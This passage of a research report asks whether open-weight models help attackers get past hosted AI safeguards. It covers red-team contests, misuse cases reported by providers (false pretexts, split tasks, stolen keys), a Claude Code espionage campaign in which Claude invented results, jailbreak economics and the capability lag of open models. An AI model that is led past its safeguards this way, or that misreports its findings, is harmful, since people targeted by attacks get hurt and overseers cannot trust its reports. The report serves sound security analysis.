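The organisers replayed successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had worked on robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer shared weaknesses. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, was among the easiest to break with attacks developed against other models.

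Most of the strong transfer went from well-defended models to poorly defended ones. That helps someone who wants to reuse an attack, but an attacker who practises on an open model as a surrogate needs the attack to transfer to a better-defended one. A later Gray Swan contest provides limited evidence about transfer in that direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes 464 participants, 13 models and 8,648 successful attacks in 272,000 attempts. Gray Swan published 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model, and none of them transferred to any closed model. Gray Swan may have chosen those 95 for release precisely because they were harmless elsewhere, so the result doesn't establish a transfer rate of zero. Some attack strategies in the same contest worked across several families of models.

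The 2025 collection shows that an attacker can often succeed by reusing other people's attacks. The organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not taken part. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attacks, most models had failed in nearly all scenarios. Because the attacks were chosen for their success, these rates are a poor guide to how often an average attempt would work. They do raise the baseline for measuring the marginal uplift from open-weight models, since an attacker can build such a collection from attacks on hosted models alone.

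The contest also casts some doubt on the idea that a target's general ability protects it. Scores on a science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted the attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). Panfilov and colleagues had found that stronger targets were harder to break, but their attackers were language models of limited ability. Human attackers may not have the same limits.

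*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* doesn't report what tools the entrants used. Some winning entries imitated the markers that separate a developer's instructions from a user's text, including a style of marker that Meta publishes with its Llama models. This is only weak evidence that entrants used open models, because they could have learned the markers from the documentation without downloading the weights. Gray Swan hid the models' names, which made it hard to choose a surrogate from the target's family.

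### Why contests may undercount open models

We found in the previous section that surrogates probably help attackers most by hiding failed attempts from the provider. These contests don't penalise failed attempts. Anthropic even left its classifiers unchanged throughout the demonstration so that people could keep attacking the same system. An entrant who can try the live target hundreds of times has little reason to practise on a surrogate. So even if no entrant had used an open model, that would tell us little about an attacker who loses an account after ten flags.

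The prizes also favour quick methods. The 2025 Gray Swan pool of $171,800 averaged about $86 per entrant, and Nasr and colleagues' paid contest had a first prize of $8,000. Few people would spend months building a new search method to win prizes of that size, as the UK institute did for Boundary Point Jailbreaking, but a criminal group or a government might do so if the model's answer were valuable enough.

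Contests are also easier than real attacks because entrants learn from an automated judge whether an answer is good enough. Anthropic's judge compared each answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. An open-weight model with its refusals removed could serve as a rough substitute for the judge, but it would be most reliable on questions it could answer itself, for which the attacker least needs a hosted model.

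Organisers could learn more by making two small rule changes. They could require winners to declare their tools and hand over their offline logs before receiving a prize, and they could close an entrant's account after a fixed number of flagged attempts. If many entrants then turned to open models, and won more often than those who didn't, that would be the first direct evidence that hiding attempts from the provider is worth the extra work of developing attacks on a surrogate model.

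## Records of real misuse

Spies and criminals lose their accounts when a provider notices them, so they have more reason than contest entrants to practise in private on an open-weight model. The best public evidence of what they do comes from investigations by providers, mainly Anthropic and OpenAI. Older research on other kinds of machine learning had already suggested that real attackers use simple methods.

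### Simple tactics and shared prompts

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that academics kept publishing powerful algorithmic attacks while real attackers used simple tactics, so security staff gave defences against the academic attacks a low priority. The paper's public evidence includes 100 phishing pages that evaded detection and the entries to a 2021 contest on beating phishing detectors. This evidence isn't about chatbots, since the paper appeared only about a month after ChatGPT.

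*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection software, still cites them for the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. But an automated search doesn't need gradients, as Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack on GPT-4 showed, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a similar random search against a malware detector. The 2022 argument is therefore better evidence against the need for surrogates than against automated attacks in general.

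At first, the simple way to jailbreak a chatbot was to copy a prompt that someone else had posted. *Do Anything Now* (2023) examined jailbreak prompts circulating online. It is named after a well-known family of these prompts, which ask the model to play a character without rules. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) sorted existing prompts by strategy, compared their effectiveness, and studied how 92 people with varied expertise wrote their own.

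### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

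The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which Anthropic estimates did 80–90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped the networks, found and exploited flaws, tried stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan.

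To get past Claude's safeguards, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, so Claude carried them out without detecting the wider purpose.

This is unlike the jailbreaks in most experiments, which test whether a model will answer a plainly harmful request. Real security testers scan networks and exploit flaws, so the group could get what it needed without making plainly forbidden requests, and adding a gibberish suffix would only have made them easier for a filter to detect.

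The sustained activity eventually triggered detection despite the pretext, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its findings. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

Anthropic doesn't name any other model used in the campaign, but it could see only what the group did with Claude. The operators might have first rehearsed their cover story on an open-weight model without leaving any trace in Anthropic's logs. Most of their other tools were ordinary open-source security programs, not open-weight models.

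A well-resourced state group chose a foreign company's monitored service even though it could have run an open-weight model privately, presumably because Claude was better enough to justify the risk. Anthropic's records wouldn't include groups that made the opposite choice, so one can't tell how common this preference was.

### How other attackers got past safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more than 40 operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds further cases. The table gives a selection, including those in which another model played a part:

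| Actor | Source | How the actor dealt with the safeguards | Other models involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer | OpenAI | Asked for harmless-looking pieces of code | None reported |
| Chinese-speaking phishing group | OpenAI | Made ordinary-looking requests | Looked into DeepSeek; use unconfirmed |
| Iranian malware developer | Anthropic | Split the work into harmless-looking web development | None reported |
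| Missile engineers in Yemen | Anthropic | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | None reported |
| French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic | Used stolen access keys | Several, not named |
| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Anthropic | Used access keys stolen from victims | None reported |
| Platform serving virus researchers | Anthropic | Hid its location and bought resold access | Sent requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models |
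| Chinese researcher on suppressing air defences | Anthropic | Split the work across sessions | Self-hosted model running alongside Claude |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Anthropic | Not described | Local models running the finished system |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | OpenAI | ChatGPT refused to plan the operation | Locally run models, mostly Chinese |

Splitting a task works because refusals depend on what a single request reveals. Claude refused nine in ten of the Iranian developer's openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the developer later spread the work over smaller sessions. When OpenAI's models refused to write malware outright, the Russian-speaking developer asked for components with legitimate uses. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts in a covert influence operation that asked for help automating logins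 and tidying lists of usernames, requests that would look unremarkable on their own.

Sometimes users got past a refusal just by rewording the request. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for an account linked to Chinese public security, but after another prompt it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. Anthropic acknowledges that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

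Stolen keys get an attacker past identity checks and bans, but the model can still refuse requests. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended in with that of their owners. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's key for about three weeks. Stolen keys give attackers some of the cover they might otherwise seek by practising on a surrogate, and the keys' owners pay for the usage.

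Organised groups can also run many queries through false accounts. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, used 273 fraudulent accounts over ten days to collect Claude's reasoning as training data. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in one ten-day period, or about 2,800 per account if both figures cover the same days. Zhipu sent more queries than Boundary Point Jailbreaking sent to Anthropic's classifiers, and used far fewer accounts than the 3,300 in the earlier estimate. But Zhipu's requests were not about weapons, so they would have set off far fewer of the alarms that estimate was based on.

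Attackers also moved to less protected models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in these operations, apart from one case of copying. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Classifiers limited a researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help.

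The closest match to a laboratory attack came from an unnamed Chinese AI lab, which sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab used the successful ones in a larger copying campaign. It searched only by querying the live service. Several of the Chinese labs that Anthropic caught publish open-weight models, but practising on those would have revealed little about Anthropic's defences around Claude's reasoning.

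### What attackers used local models for

At least three of Anthropic's cases involved a language model that the attacker ran or planned to run locally. Anthropic doesn't name the models, but they were probably open-weight or derived from open-weight models, since people outside the big labs can rarely run anything else. Anthropic doesn't describe the local model as helping to get past Claude's safeguards in any of the three cases.

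The attackers instead used Claude for the difficult engineering and local models for sensitive work that had to continue if Anthropic closed the account. The consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs entirely on local models and can write an intelligence file on any phone number. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from developing it further with Claude, but the system stayed in use. A Russian freelance group used Claude to write software for attack drones that were meant to carry a small language model. The Chinese air-defence researcher connected targeting software to a model on an internal network.

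OpenAI's case involving Chinese law enforcement comes closer to showing an open-weight model used in place of a hosted one. A user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal. The wider programme used locally run models, but it also had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. People may have done the planning themselves, so the case doesn't show that the campaign depended on an open-weight model.

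The developer of the virus-research platform replaced Claude more systematically, building a fallback that sent sensitive biology requests to other companies' models. The developer tested the service by checking that requests Claude normally rejected never reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether these more permissive models had open weights. The operator regained access to Claude within days of being banned, so it evidently still wanted Claude for the rest of the work.

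Buyers of resold access can't always tell which model they are using. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to "Claude", secretly passed the requests to a different model and stole its customers' login details. Customers of other models have also been given Claude instead. Over ten days, Moonshot sent Anthropic almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Kimi. Most went to Claude Opus. DeepSeek did something similar with some of its users.

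One of Moonshot's customers, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person's movements. The customer had chosen a Chinese model but exposed the work to an American company. An open-weight model keeps an attacker's work private only when the attacker runs it themselves, and some apparent misuse of open-weight models may be misuse of hosted ones.

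### What the providers miss

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the largest published count of misuse, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies what people used Claude for, but does not record how they got past its safeguards or which other models they had. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. The share that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

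The set of 832 accounts also includes only those with enough detail to classify. Anthropic chose its 2026 case studies because they were notable or new, and warns that they aren't typical. So we can't tell from these reports what share of attackers use open-weight models.

Careless people are probably overrepresented in these records, because attackers who prepare offline leave providers much less to detect. For example, a worker in a Cambodian fraud operation gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their identity but repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

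The reports are better evidence of which methods are sufficient. False pretexts, split tasks, stolen keys and weaker hosted models were enough for many serious operations, and Anthropic describes no machine-optimised suffix or altered image in any of its 2026 cases. Harmful work on hacking and surveillance software closely resembles legitimate work, so attackers had little need for more elaborate methods. They might need such methods when a strict classifier always blocks a request, but in these cases they switched to another model instead.

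### Are the best jailbreaks being saved?

Skilled attackers may also be missing from the reports because they are keeping their strongest methods for more capable models, a possibility raised in the July 2026 essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to find and block, so an attacker might prefer to wait and use it on a model that can do more damage.

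The essay makes the trade-off precise with a toy model. Suppose a jailbreak has a half-life of $h$ months, meaning that its chance of still working halves in that time. Suppose also that misusing a model is worth one unit today and gains another unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes $\tau$ months. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is then

$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right),$$

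and the best delay is

$$\Delta^* = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h}{\ln 2} - \tau\right).$$

The essay takes $\tau$ to be 4.3 months, based on estimates by the research group METR of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to complete longer tasks. That gives:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 times |
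| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

The answer depends mostly on the half-life of jailbreaks, which nobody has measured. According to the essay, secret flaws in ordinary software last a median of about five years. Jailbreaks of the best-defended models probably don't last nearly as long, because providers retrain the models and replace the classifiers every few months.

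The essay doesn't consider that open-weight models weaken the case for waiting to use a jailbreak. An attacker gains from a jailbreak only what the hosted model can do beyond the best model available without one. In the toy model, if open-weight models trail hosted ones by a constant $L$ months, the hosted model is always worth $L/\tau$ more than the open one. This advantage doesn't grow, so the attacker gains nothing by waiting and should use the jailbreak at once, before it stops working. Waiting still makes sense if the value of misuse grows faster than the essay assumes, or if hosted models are about to gain an ability that open-weight models will lack for a long time.

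According to the essay, it is "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it gives no example, and there is no sign of stockpiling in the operations described here. That is only weak evidence against the idea, since an unused jailbreak leaves no trace. A provider might suspect stockpiling if an account with no earlier failed attempts jailbroke a new model on its first day, but an attack perfected on an open-weight surrogate would look the same.

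## Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

How long a closed model is worth jailbreaking depends on the capability lag, the number of months before an open-weight model can do the same job. The lag is a constant in the toy model of stockpiling, but published measurements range from two to ten months.

### The size of the lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, came out on 4 November 2026, matching the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest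 American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Older models show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

The lag on hacking seems to be longer. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 narrow tasks, from novice to expert level, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June, did as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

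Other groups have measured the lag in different ways. The research group Epoch AI bases the estimates in *Open-weight models* on a combined index of many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same approach to hacking alone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder both compare the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

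| Measured by | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, narrow tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, simulated networks | up to 7 months |
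| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the measurements differ

Some of the spread depends on whether developers can see the test in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Open-model developers may be training on material that resembles the public tests, but PortBench is also harder, which leaves more room for a gap to show.

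Developers can also change the lag in one subject without changing it in others. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On Barry's combined index, the same model trailed closed models by six to seven months.

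*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data and exercises from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping general coding skills. The UK's AISI then tested the model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones, and found it about level with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published 8 December 2026). Kimi's weights were published about five months after Mythos 5's release, so removing the data didn't keep the model far behind the frontier, perhaps because a good programmer already has much of what a hacker needs. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability.

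In July, the institute would not predict whether open models could match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made that spring. The December result shows that one open model now has, with about the usual lag.

### Biology

Biology has no comparable measurement. The closest is a secondhand report in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI that put GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, publishes a combined index of biological ability for models from nine companies, which could be used to calculate a lag if it includes enough open-weight models.

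On graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91% in CAISI's tests and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. Both scores are close to the maximum, and multiple-choice questions are a poor measure of whether a model can help someone whose experiment has failed. CAISI's separate biology test measured how often and in how much detail models answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. The lag in cyber capabilities is not a reliable estimate of the lag in biology either. The UK institute warns against using it that way, and the two lags could be very different if an open-model developer filters biology out of the training data.

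The gap in the evidence on biology is unfortunate. A capable open-weight model would add most to an attacker's options there, because none of the AI Security Leaderboard's four hosted models was cheap to jailbreak in that domain.

### How well open models hold their refusals

An open-weight model is a useful substitute for a closed one only if it complies with harmful requests, and the safeguards of current open models are easy to bypass. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The model complied with 0.3% of them when asked directly and with up to 99.4% when they used an attack on its safeguards. The same attack on the safeguards worked in all the domains without changes, so once one person finds it, others can copy it. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI,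 reports a similar weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In an earlier study, *Illusory Safety* (2025), FAR.AI tested how further training affects refusals in an open-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 and three closed models that customers could retrain through the provider: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All four were vulnerable, so in early 2025 refusals could be trained out of some closed models as well as open ones. A provider can screen customers' training data or stop offering retraining, but neither is possible once a model has been downloaded. Open models with their refusals removed circulate under the name "abliterated", and *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, discusses them as a problem in terrorist misuse.

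Attackers, including criminals who already run local models, may not need to remove an open model's safeguards before using it for hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with public jailbreaks, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved building working exploits. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused the UK institute's requests, but the institute got past these refusals by asking again.

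### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer worse than it could. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, set out to measure the loss. Nobody can easily grade instructions for a weapon, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke them with eight published methods. They define the tax as the share of accuracy lost:

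$$\text{tax} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after the jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy of the model without refusals}}.$$

In the worst case, the jailbreak cut the model's accuracy by 92%, so the model answered but was almost always wrong. Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy far less, even when they got past refusals about as often. CAISI found a similar effect in GLM-5.2, where public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

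Jailbreaking appears to reduce a model's accuracy mainly when the method is clumsy, since hosted models lost little accuracy when the UK institute's experts jailbroke them. An attacker who copies a jailbreak from a forum may get less accurate answers than the experts did.

Suppose the open-weight model answers a share $o$ of questions correctly and the closed model a share $c$. The jailbroken closed model is the better choice only if the tax is below $1 - o/c$, assuming that unlocking the open model costs it nothing. CAISI ran GPT-5.5 with its outer safeguards switched off, so its scores give an idea of where that break-even point lies:

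| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Break-even tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 79.0% | 6% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% | 44% |
| Building exploits for a browser engine | 21.4% | 40.7% | 47% |

On knowledge questions, even a small jailbreak tax cancels the closed model's lead, and the lead in the first row is small enough that it could be partly chance. On building exploits, a jailbroken GPT-5.5 could lose 40% of its accuracy and still beat GLM-5.2. The jailbreak tax therefore gives attackers much more reason to use an open model when they need something explained than when they need the model to do a difficult technical job.

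Cost has the same effect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower bound of about $14,000 for jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. At the prices the UK institute used, that would pay for about 300 long attempts at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2, though the attempts are useless if GLM-5.2 can't do the task.

### How long a jailbreak matters

Take a closed model that attackers can reach and that has just gained a dangerous ability. Someone finds a working jailbreak after $j$ months. An open-weight model that can do the same task, and that the attacker can actually run, arrives after $L$ months. The jailbreak makes a difference only between those two dates, a window of

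$$W = \max(0,\, L - j).$$

Before $j$, the safeguards hold. After $L$, the attacker can use the open model instead. With lags taken from the measurements above, the window in months is:

| Lag before a usable open model | Jailbreak on the first day | After 1 month | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (general index, at release) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 months (narrow cyber tasks) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
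| 7 months (long network attacks) | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 months (private benchmarks, upper figure) | 10 | 9 | 7 |

The first column applies to the UK institute's experts, who break well-defended models within a working day. An attacker who waits for a jailbreak to become public belongs in a column further to the right. The table assumes that the jailbreak keeps working. If the provider patches it after a few weeks, the attacker loses access for parts of the window.

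Measurements of the lag should start when attackers can first use the closed model. A model limited to selected partners doesn't count until its developer releases a public version or someone steals access.

How long an ability takes to reach open models also depends on when those models are released. Abilities at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 became available in open weights after 64 days, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released. An ability slightly beyond K3.1 Pro won't be available until the next strong open model. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights of the previous version, Kimi K3, at the end of July, about 14 weeks before those of K3.1 Pro. If the next version takes as long, and no other developer releases a comparable model first, an ability that K3.1 Pro narrowly lacks would take more than five months to become available in open weights, instead of two.

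By the time open models catch up with a closed model, newer closed models can do longer tasks. If open models trail by $L$ months and the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every $\tau$ months, closed models can handle tasks $2^{L/\tau}$ times as long as open models can. With Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, that ratio is 1.74. When a closed model can complete 12-hour tasks about half the time, an open model can do the same with tasks of about seven hours, so an attacker needs the jailbreak only for tasks between those lengths. With a lag of seven months, the open model's limit would fall to about five hours.

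Mozilla also estimates that open models are improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If the trend continued in a straight line, the gap would close in about 11 months. Epoch AI's general estimates of the gap give little support for this, since they were about three months in October 2025 and have averaged four months since January 2026.

The marginal uplift from open weights rises abruptly when an open model gains an ability that only closed models had. Suppose the best route without an open-weight model gets 2 of 100 requests answered, as with the strongly guarded model in the earlier example. Using an open model as a substitute adds nothing until it has the ability. Once it can answer 80 of the 100, the uplift is 78 points, more than any surrogate attack on text safeguards is likely to provide. The jump is bigger when the closed model's safeguards are better.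 But if a weakly guarded hosted model gains the ability first, the attacker can already get it easily, and the open release adds much less.

### Long tasks, hardware and running costs

Small differences in reliability compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 32-step attack 72% of the time if it can't recover from mistakes. At 95% per step, it completes only 19%. This may help explain why open models look weaker on simulated networks than on narrow tasks. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found in a joint test with the UK institute that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step corporate attack on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, places the model's overall hacking ability near that of GPT-5.2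 and Claude Opus 4.6. But GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, often finishing only the early stages.

An attacker who wants a complete, unattended operation may therefore need the closed model some months longer than one who wants help with a single flaw. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for narrow tasks. The UK institute tested models on only a few networks, without active defenders, and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. A person can also step in where the open model gets stuck, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did when Claude invented results.

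Hardware adds a further delay for anyone who wants to run a model privately. Moonshot describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model of the three-trillion-parameter class. Storing that many parameters takes between 1.5 and 3 terabytes, depending on compression, which requires at least 11 to 22 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. CAISI ran the smaller GLM-5.2 on rented chips of that kind, and a state agency could easily do the same. Someone with a gaming computer has to wait until a smaller model is equally capable. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the frontier of up to a year earlier, so $L$ could be 12 months for that person. Commercial services also host open-weight models for anyone who pays, which removes the wait but gives another company a record of the work.

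Open models are mostly cheaper to use. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. Running a model on a private machine that sits idle much of the time would cost more per task.

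Extra computation can make up for some missing ability. In the Lyptus study, giving the closed GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens raised the length of hacking task it could complete from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That gain of about 3.4-fold is larger than the 1.74-fold difference between closed and open models in Mozilla's data. If open models benefit even half as much from extra computation, a patient attacker could shorten the lag by spending more. The network tests give some reason to doubt that they do, since GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled with plenty of its budget left.

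Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The work didn't require a jailbreak or the best closed model. Money can still be a barrier to ambitious work, but a criminal group could easily afford this amount.

### Using both models at once

The window calculation assumes that one model does the whole task. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can instead split the task between models, without jailbreaking the closed one. The closed model does the difficult parts that look harmless, and a weaker open-weight model does the easy parts that are plainly harmful. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus and the open Llama 2 70B each produced the vulnerable code that the researchers wanted at most 3% of the time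 alone, but 43% of the time together.

When a task divides this way, the relevant lag is how far open models trail closed ones on its hardest *openly harmful* step. That lag may be zero even when the whole task is far beyond any open model.

The 2024 experiments used short tasks and models that are now old. In a long project, a monitor like Brown and colleagues' may also detect the attacker's purpose by analyzing the harmless-looking requests together. Better open models help the attacker avoid this too, because they can handle more of the revealing steps, so the closed model's provider sees less evidence of that purpose.

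## A case report: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Nobody could use Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026 because the US government had responded to a jailbreak with export controls. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't already get from other models, including an open-weight one.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had applied to any model. The company had doubled the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

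Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals in the United States and abroad from using either model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* that the ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

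On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day with a new classifier trained to block Amazon's technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed, as conditions of the return, to look for security flaws itself, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

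Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier, part of the settlement, flags ordinary users' harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### Anthropic's case that the jailbreak was minor

Anthropic disputed the severity from the start. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* quotes the company describing a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 were among those that could identify them. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

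Kimi K2.7 is the strongest example on that list because anyone can run it without a provider's classifiers. Anthropic doesn't say whether it tested the hosted models with their normal safeguards on. If it turned them off, an attacker might still have needed a jailbreak to get the same help from GPT-5.5.

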